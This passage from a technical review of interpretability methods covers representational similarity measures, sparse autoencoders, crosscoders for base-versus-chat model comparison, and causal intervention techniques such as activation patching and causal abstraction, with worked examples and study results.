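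With plain gradient descent in very small steps, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score, however many examples they trained on. The starting weights determine how stretched the representation is, and this kind of training barely changes that. When weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, was added, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards.

The theory fitted more realistic networks less well. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures and predicted that, without weight decay, pairs of runs would not reliably agree on nearest neighbours, but all 96 pairs did.

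### Similarity as usable information

The measures can look like a collection of unrelated recipes. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect them by asking what a limited observer could learn from each representation. Encrypted activity, for instance, contains all the information in the original, but a simple predictor without the key can't use it. The usable information in a representation Z about a quantity Y is

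I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

V is the family of predictors the observer may use, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average −ln p that any predictor in V achieves given Z, where p is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct Y.

Two representations are similar, on this account, if each can be reconstructed from the other with the maps in V. The score in one direction is

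S(X → Y) = 1 − (smallest squared error in predicting Y from X) / (variance of Y)

and the overall score is the lower of the two directions. If V contains all linear maps, the original and stretched adding networks score 1. The original and third networks score 0.5, because the sum alone explains only half the variance of the original's units. If V contains only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, the scores are 0.60 and 0.50. Allowing more maps can raise a score but never lower it, so a statement that two networks are similar is incomplete until it says which maps are allowed.

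Functional similarity concerns what the activity can be used for. Researchers measure it by stitching: they run the early layers of one network, pass the activity through a map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. They divide the combined network's accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy, and the score is again the lower of the results for the two directions. The original and third adding networks can be stitched perfectly both ways because each needs only the sum from the other, so they are functionally identical for addition even though their representational similarity is 0.5.

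Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations can reconstruct each other perfectly, and combining two allowed maps always gives another allowed map, then the representations are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. But two representations can be functionally similar for a task without being able to reconstruct each other perfectly, as the adding networks show, because the task may need only part of what a representation contains.

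If two networks are perfectly similar in this sense, the later layers of one could use the other's activity as input, but the networks may still give different answers.

Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained vision networks. In the simplest, fully connected networks, the score based on rotations and scaling accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 91 per cent of the variation in RSA, but only 65 per cent for SVCCA. So CKA and RSA behave roughly like tests of whether one representation can be rotated and rescaled into the other. Stitching almost always preserved more than 95 per cent of the accuracy as representational similarity approached 1, and often did at low similarity. The study did not include transformers or compare networks of different types.

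### Learning which maps to allow

Under this account, the researcher has to choose V. Thobani and colleagues propose choosing it by experiment, at least for comparisons with brains. Two healthy mice presumably see by the same mechanism, so any map needed to predict one mouse's neural responses from another's should also be allowed when comparing a model with a mouse. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of maps that predicts responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. Maps from this class must then predict the animals' responses from the model's, and the model's from the animals', as well as they predict one animal's from another's.

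They first tried this on artificial networks, where they could record every unit. The population consisted of copies of one model of the mouse visual system, trained from different random seeds. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, which might suggest the copies had learned different things.

The trouble came from the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's total input into its activity. These networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Before this step, corresponding layers in two copies were close to linearly related. The softplus disturbed the relation, and the weights into the next layer largely restored it. Thobani and colleagues call this zippering, and they built a map that allows for it:

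predicted activity = f(A f⁻¹(x))

Here x is the activity of one copy, f is the softplus and A is a fitted linear map. This mapping predicted the activity of the other copies much better than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million activity patterns did not do substantially better, so there was probably little room for improvement.

A good class of maps must also keep different layers apart, or it would make everything look alike. To test this, they calculated for each layer of each copy

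s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and b its average dissimilarity to other layers. A value near 1 means that the maps align matching layers and separate the rest. The zippering map did better than linear regression and RSA. The seven-layer network was flexible enough to make different layers resemble one another. Soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual units while allowing for populations of different sizes, also did badly, because it failed to recognise the same layer in two copies.

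Yamins and Nayebi proved that units match one to one in networks with no redundancy. Since soft matching failed on these copies, they apparently did not meet the theorem's conditions, either because they had redundant units or because their layers were only approximately related by linear maps.

Avitan and Golan had found a trade-off between prediction and discrimination among linear maps. The zippering map improved both because it added specific knowledge about the mechanism instead of general flexibility. Thobani and colleagues compared only a few candidate classes of map, so a smaller or more accurate class may exist. They also don't know the exact activation function of real neurons. In the simulated population, an approximate version of the map still beat linear regression, though by less than the exact version. They report that maps chosen this way accurately predicted activity in mouse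 recordings and human brain scans while still separating different brain areas.

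## Finding features that recur across networks

A similarity score can show that two networks' representations are similar without identifying what they share. To find out, researchers break the hidden activity into features, which are properties of the input that a network encodes, and check which ones also appear in other networks.

Hidden units are the obvious candidates for features. Researchers can give several networks the same inputs, correlate each unit's activity with that of every unit in the other networks, and keep the units that have a close match in every network. Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2024 that some units recur across training runs of GPT-2, as Wilam (2026) notes in *What, Where, and How*. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so even a unit that recurs may not correspond to one feature.

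### Why one unit responds to several things

There is generally no reason for a network to give each feature its own unit. In the third adding network, both hidden units respond to both x1 and x2, although two units would have been enough to represent each input separately.

Networks may also have more features than units. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, holds that a network gives each feature a direction in its activity space and adds up the directions of whichever features are present:

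x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activity of n units, the f's are the directions of m features, and m is much larger than n. The a's are the features' strengths, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input.

A network can encode three features in two units by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature's strength by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. The first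 unit also looks polysemantic, because its activity changes with all three features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can record the activity but doesn't know the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover them. Its hidden layer is often 16 to 64 times as wide as the layer it analyses. The encoder turns the activity x into a longer list of numbers, z, and the decoder uses z to reconstruct x:

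z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The analysed network stays fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ... + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, so most of its entries end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of z belongs to one item in the autoencoder's dictionary. The item's direction is a column of W_dec, and a row of W_enc with its bias determines when the item is active.

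The example with three features shows how the penalty can favour the right directions. A dictionary with those three directions needs only one item, with an activity of 1, to reconstruct any single feature. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can also reconstruct everything, but it needs two items for the second feature, with activities of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ instead of λ. This comparison assumes that every direction has a length of 1. The usual training recipe fixes the lengths because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions, the same rescaling that produced the stretched adding network.

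In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field used it to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Many newer designs replace the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active features. TopK autoencoders keep only the k most active features for each input, while BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others.

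In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools find the right features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity to a learned feature was above 0.8. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per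 cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features.

### Readable features in random networks

Nobody has a list of the correct features for a real network, so researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its items make sense. There are too many items to read by hand, so a language model describes each one from the passages that activate it, for example as "adverbs that express frequency". The item's score depends on how well a model can use the description to predict where the item is active.

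Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also randomised the models' weights and trained autoencoders on the randomised models. In many settings, the dictionaries from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only when the input was noise, with each occurrence of a word given a new random vector.

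Information about the input words survives random layers, as it did in the probing experiments, so an autoencoder can find readable items for individual words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words, or parts of words, activated each item. In trained models this number grew in later layers, while in random models it stayed at one or a few. A readable item for a single word is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything, and an item that responds to many different expressions of one idea is better evidence.

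Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version they fixed the item directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. They trained these dictionaries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with normal ones:

| Measure | Normal training | Restricted training |
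|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is not entirely random, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets training set 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. Even so, these standard measures barely distinguish a freely trained dictionary from one whose directions were mostly fixed.

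### Matching separately trained dictionaries

The most direct way to look for shared features is to train a dictionary on each network and match items between the dictionaries. Before comparing networks, we need to know how well two dictionaries of the same network match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

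The order of items in a dictionary is arbitrary, so items were matched using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The matching was done once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. An item counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 items were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

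Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched items only slowly. With nine, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's items still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these items had good descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so one training run can evidently miss features that another finds.

The overlap also depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the autoencoders. Larger dictionaries and more active items reduced it, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older penalty agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the penalty and smaller dictionaries had found over 90 per cent of items in common. But TopK recovered the most features in the artificial test, so higher agreement between dictionaries doesn't necessarily mean they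 are more accurate.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activity, not a complete list of the features a network uses. The loss has many local minima, and a broad category can be split into narrower ones in several ways. To address this, Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train two dictionaries from different seeds and push them to agree. This should favour features that do not depend on the seed, although the dictionaries can also agree on something that isn't a feature of the network.

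Two dictionaries can also match because they began training with the same starting values. Korznikov and colleagues observed that item directions often stay close to their starting values. If so, dictionaries that share those values will resemble each other whatever they have learned. Another group matched items between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the dictionaries' makers that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same random seed.

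### Matching after a rotation

When the networks differ too, they may have the same features but in different directions. Each block of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and adjust all the weights that read from it and write to it, the outputs can stay the same. This rotation is a special case of the matrix Q from the adding networks. The training task doesn't favour one rotation over another, so there is little reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same one.

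McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether a dictionary from one network works on another, using nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and a much smaller transformer that checked whether brackets matched. A dictionary from one copy reconstructed another's activity less accurately than a constant average would. McCann then used a single batch of inputs to find the rotation R that best aligned the two copies' activity, the same calculation as for the Procrustes distance. After the rotation, the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as it did on the network it came from, with a gap of at most 0.025.

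The rotation was about as large as one chosen at random. For a rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries)

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. In a random rotation the diagonal entries nearly cancel out, so the distance from I is about √(2d). Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, which gives 32, and the fitted rotations matched this to within 0.1 per cent.

McCann also reports that the dictionaries' decoder directions matched without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves almost every direction nearly at right angles to where it started. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. The dictionaries may instead have begun with the same random directions and stayed near them, in which case the match would not be evidence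 about the networks. Either way, running one network's dictionary on the other is a better test than comparing decoder directions.

Explained variance is still a weak test of whether features match. If a few directions carry most of the variance, as Salfati found in GPT-2, a rotation that aligns only those can restore most of the score while leaving many weaker features unmatched. Rotation also can't explain the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, since both of their dictionaries decompose the same activity from the same network. Pythia-70m is very small by current standards, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

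### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several networks at once. Thasarathan and colleagues did this for a small set of networks with what they called universal sparse autoencoders. Lindsey and colleagues introduced a related tool, the crosscoder, in 2024. One common use is to compare a base language model with the version that its developers have trained further to hold conversations. For each input, the crosscoder computes one list of item activities, z, from both models' activity. It then reconstructs each model with its own set of directions:

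base reconstruction = Σⱼ zⱼ d_j^base + b^base

chat reconstruction = Σⱼ zⱼ d_j^chat + b^chat

An item's two directions may be completely different, so a rotation between the models does no harm. Their lengths should show which model uses the item:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 if the base and chat directions have equal length, 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Items with Δ close to 1 look like concepts that the extra training introduced.

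Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder can produce such differences where none exist. Its loss includes a penalty of zⱼ(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) for each item, which causes two problems.

**Shrinkage.** Suppose a feature is strong in the chat model but has strength only c in the base model. If the item's activity is 1 and we ignore all other items, training sets the base length d to minimise (c − d)² + λd. This gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.3, a feature with strength 0.1 in the base model disappears from the base reconstruction, and the item looks exclusive to the chat model.

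A crosscoder can represent a feature that two models share with one shared item or with a separate item for each model. If the directions have length 1 and the activity is 1, either option adds 2 to the penalty. Because the loss is the same, training can split the shared feature into two apparent differences between the models, which is called decoupling.

To detect false differences, Minder and colleagues took each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model and calculated how much of its chat direction best fit the base model's activity. They then divided this amount by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. In the Gemma 2 2B models, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them showed signs of shrinkage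 or decoupling.

A BatchTopK crosscoder largely solved both problems. It doesn't directly penalise long directions, and splitting a feature uses two of its limited number of active items instead of one. It labelled fewer items as exclusive to the chat model, but more of them really were exclusive, including items for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes a stricter design. It divides the dictionary in advance into items for model A, items for model B and shared items, and fixes each model-specific item's direction in the other model at zero. This reserves space for differences that a standard crosscoder might overlook. But an item in A's part has no direction in B by design, so the missing direction does not prove that B lacks the feature. A feature that both models have could still appear once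 in A's part and once in B's, so the ratio test remains useful.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Comparing many networks by matching thousands of dictionary items for every pair would be laborious. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used a smaller set of dimensions, defined by images instead of units. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in each model:

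S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here z_i is the activity for photograph i in the layer before the output, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. Any rotation of W's columns would give the same product, but requiring non-negative entries rules out most rotations. Fits to the same model from different random starts agreed fairly well, with a median score of 0.84 on the scale used to compare models.

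To score a dimension's universality, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another using the Hungarian algorithm. The score for each pair was the squared cosine similarity of the two columns. Unrelated columns without negative entries still have some similarity, so they shuffled the photographs and calibrated the scores much as Gröger and colleagues had done, with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the threshold. A dimension's universality is its average calibrated score across the other 161 models. The highest was 0.54. Several controls show what the averages mean:

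| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5 per cent of chance matches exceed the threshold. Trained models share dimensions that are not simply present in the pixels or in untrained networks. The evidence that these dimensions are learned is the score of only 0.047 between untrained and trained networks, which shows that training replaces one set of common dimensions with another. Agreement among trained networks is not enough to show learning, because untrained networks agree with one another about as much (last row). Random layers applied to the same photographs also produce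 common structure.

People shown the top photographs for a sample of dimensions could usually interpret the universal ones. They found no clear pattern in 4 per cent of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78 per cent of the least universal. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions reflected a concept such as animals or food, sometimes combined with a visual property such as colour. But universal dimensions were no more important than others for reconstructing a model's own similarities.

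Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted both brain activity and human odd-one-out choices. The correlation was 0.74 for recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, and 0.76 for the human choices. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 per cent of the human choices and the less universal half 37 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Among untrained networks, universality barely correlated with how well they predicted brain activity (0.06). It correlated more strongly with how well they predicted human choices (0.67), though their predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

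Mahner and colleagues suggest that models and brains converge because the same visual world shapes both. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy explained its universality, and architecture had no significant effect. However, in one group of 25 models that shared an architecture and a set of images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. The correlation with brain activity may therefore partly reflect a difference between broadly and narrowly trained models. Most of the models in the collection were built for tasks that people find useful, which could also favour human-like dimensions.

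The method relies on distances, so features with little variance hardly affect it. It also cannot recover features in superposition, so a dimension that seems specific to one model may be a mixture of features that other models also have.

### Same concepts, different layers

Networks can also encode the same concepts but process them in different places. Wilam compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. A programming language's grammar lists its constructs in advance, so Wilam could use the same list for both models without having to match learned dictionaries.

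For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote prompts that all contained the concept but varied in other respects. Set A consists of the neurons that were active in every prompt. Other prompts used the word "for" without a loop, for example in a comment or a variable name, and gave a second set, B. The measure is the share of neurons that respond to the concept but not to the mere word:

concept fraction = (number of neurons in A but not in B) / (number in A)

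Largely the same concepts had high fractions in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The number of active neurons for a group of simple Python keywords, such as "break" and "import", rose sharply at layers 2 to 3 in Qwen. In DeepSeek, it stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 and then climbed steadily. Wilam concludes that networks represent the same things but differ in where and how they process them.

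Much of the agreement may come from the languages themselves. Wilam links a concept's fraction to how ambiguous its keyword is, and the keywords are equally ambiguous for both models. Rosenberg had found something similar in NETtalk, where the arrangement of the vowels came largely from spelling statistics.

Some of the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek could come from the threshold used to count active neurons. A neuron counted as active in either model if the size of its activity exceeded 0.5, but a network's activity can often change scale without changing its outputs. With only two models, Wilam also cannot tell whether architecture, training data or chance caused the gap. If the gap is real, a researcher who finds a concept at layer 18 of one model can expect to find it in another, but will have to search for the layer again.

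## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervention

Several networks may share a feature without using it, just as a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. To find out what a part of a network does, researchers change it while the network runs and see what happens to the output. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can read every internal value and set it to any number.

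### Ablation

Ablation tests a part of a network by removing its contribution. The researcher runs the network normally, runs it again on the same input with the part's activity overwritten, and compares the outputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several choices for the new value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activity over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the part's activity on another input.

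Different ways of replacing a component's value can give opposite results. Suppose a network computes y = h1 + h2 − 5, where h1 equals the input and h2 is always 5. Setting h2 to zero makes every output wrong by 5, so h2 looks important. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing. The correct output depends on h2 being 5, but h2 carries no information about the input.

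Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin (its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one) by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons hardly changed it. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions also hardly changed the margin. This was because their activity was nearly the same for every question, which a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

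### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activity at one layer and one position in the text with the saved activity from the same place.

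If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activity was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers repeat the third step across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Often one of the two prompts is a corrupted version of the other, with the information needed for the task removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted value into a normal run to test whether the part is necessary, while denoising puts a normal value into a corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient.

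Noising and denoising can give different results when parts can replace one another. Suppose two units are on in the normal run and off in the corrupted one, and the network answers correctly if either is on. Noising one unit doesn't change the answer because the other is still on, so neither looks necessary. Denoising either one restores the answer. If the network instead needs both units, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one does not restore it.

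Patching one place at a time can therefore miss joint effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it can miss in an idealised case, where the output is a cubic polynomial in the patched values and the connections between them are affine (linear plus a constant). With two values u and v, measured from their unpatched levels, the polynomial has ten terms. Three of them (uv, u²v and uv²) stay at zero unless both values change, so single patches cannot detect 30 per cent of the terms. With five values, they cannot detect 40 of 56 terms, or 71.4 per cent.

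### Predicting the result of a transplant

A proposed algorithm predicts exactly what the output should be after patching. Checking that prediction is a stricter test than looking for any change in the output, which is all the researcher has done so far. Patching used in this way is called an interchange intervention, although *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats the two terms as synonyms.

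Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Suppose we think that a certain group of hidden units, L, holds S.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 6, 9), where the output is 19, and save the activity of L.
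3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity of L with the saved activity.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 6 = 10 while c is still 3, so the predicted output is 13.

Other hypotheses about L predict other outputs:

| What L holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a + c | 13 + 2 = 15 |
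| b + c | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |

Researchers have to choose the inputs carefully. In their example, Geiger and colleagues take the activity from (4, 5, 6), which gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding number in (1, 2, 3), so transplanting any of the three pairs would give 12, and this test alone could not show which pair L holds. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests hypotheses of this kind on GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the model might hold the numbers separately, have added one of the three pairs, or have added all three.

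### Causal abstraction

When every such prediction is correct, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A formal definition, set out in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), starts by dividing the network's units into blocks that do not overlap. Each variable in the algorithm gets one block, and any remaining units go into an unused block. A map then translates the activity of each block into a value of its variable. Let τ stand for all these maps together, and let ω translate a change to a block into the matching change to a variable. The algorithm is a constructive causal abstraction if, for every intervention I on whole blocks,

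τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (transplants for which the network gives the predicted output) / (transplants tried)

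This test does not depend on the scale of the hidden units, because the transplanted activity comes from the same network. If we copy the first hidden unit's activity for the input (4, 7) into a run on (1, 2), the original adding network outputs 4 + 2 = 6. In the stretched network the transplanted value is 40 instead of 4, but the output weight of 0.1 turns it back into 4, so the output is again 6. The third network outputs 7, the average of the two sums, 11 and 3, which shows that it adds in another way.

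Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A version of BERT got 88 per cent of difficult examples right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler recurrent network got 46 per cent right and showed no such structure.

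A variable may also be spread over many units that hold other variables too. Researchers then use an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. They replace the values of some coordinates with those from another run, then apply φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search finds φ by training it to make the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions. If φ is a rotation, the search can find the same variable in networks that hold it in different directions. But φ is trained to fit the hypothesis, so a good match may come partly from that training.

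### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

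They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. They tested each circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the unit's activity. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid labellings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and looking for groups of units that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula.

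Most of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and a circuit with two binary inputs has only four cases to get right. The more serious problem is that two incompatible algorithms both passed every interchange test.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, as Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle would suggest. The problem also appeared in a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones,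 where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues say that whether this matters depends on the goal. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network is enough for those purposes, but understanding how the network works requires stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest applying causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation has to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes.

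### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about alignment maps. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as transplants use only activity that real inputs can produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

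- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some pattern of activity at each layer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Because each input has its own pattern of activity, φ can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, calculates the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and writes this value into the coordinates reserved for it. A transplant usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map that combination to whatever activity gives the predicted output. The network then passes the test even though φ performed the algorithm's computation.

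Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice, even for networks that did not meet the last assumption. Their task was indirect object identification, in which a model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was close to 100 per cent for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

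However, IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. This check is useful because a map that has found a real variable should also work for new names. IIA for one algorithm on a different task also stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear maps they used were not flexible enough.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues accept this where there is reason to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly, but some networks encode them nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, though it reports no known example of a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. It treats the choice of which maps to allow as part of the wider problem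 of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. The same choice arose with probes, and with the matrix W in Avitan and Golan's odd-one-out study, where more flexibility made the right network harder to identify.

Interventions based on linear maps can also give misleading results. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2. The first equals the input but has no connection to the output. The output equals h2, which is always 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. An intervention could swap only the part of the activity that lies along the diagonal direction, halfway between h1 and h2. Moving that part from a run with input 1 to a run with input 0 changes the activity from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes 0.5. The intervention makes the output depend on information in h1 that the network doesn't normally use.

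*Parasite Features* (2026) proves conditions under which linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in this way, and finds examples in experiments. In one, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps restricted to rotations were less prone to such false pathways but sometimes missed real variables.

### Circuits in language models

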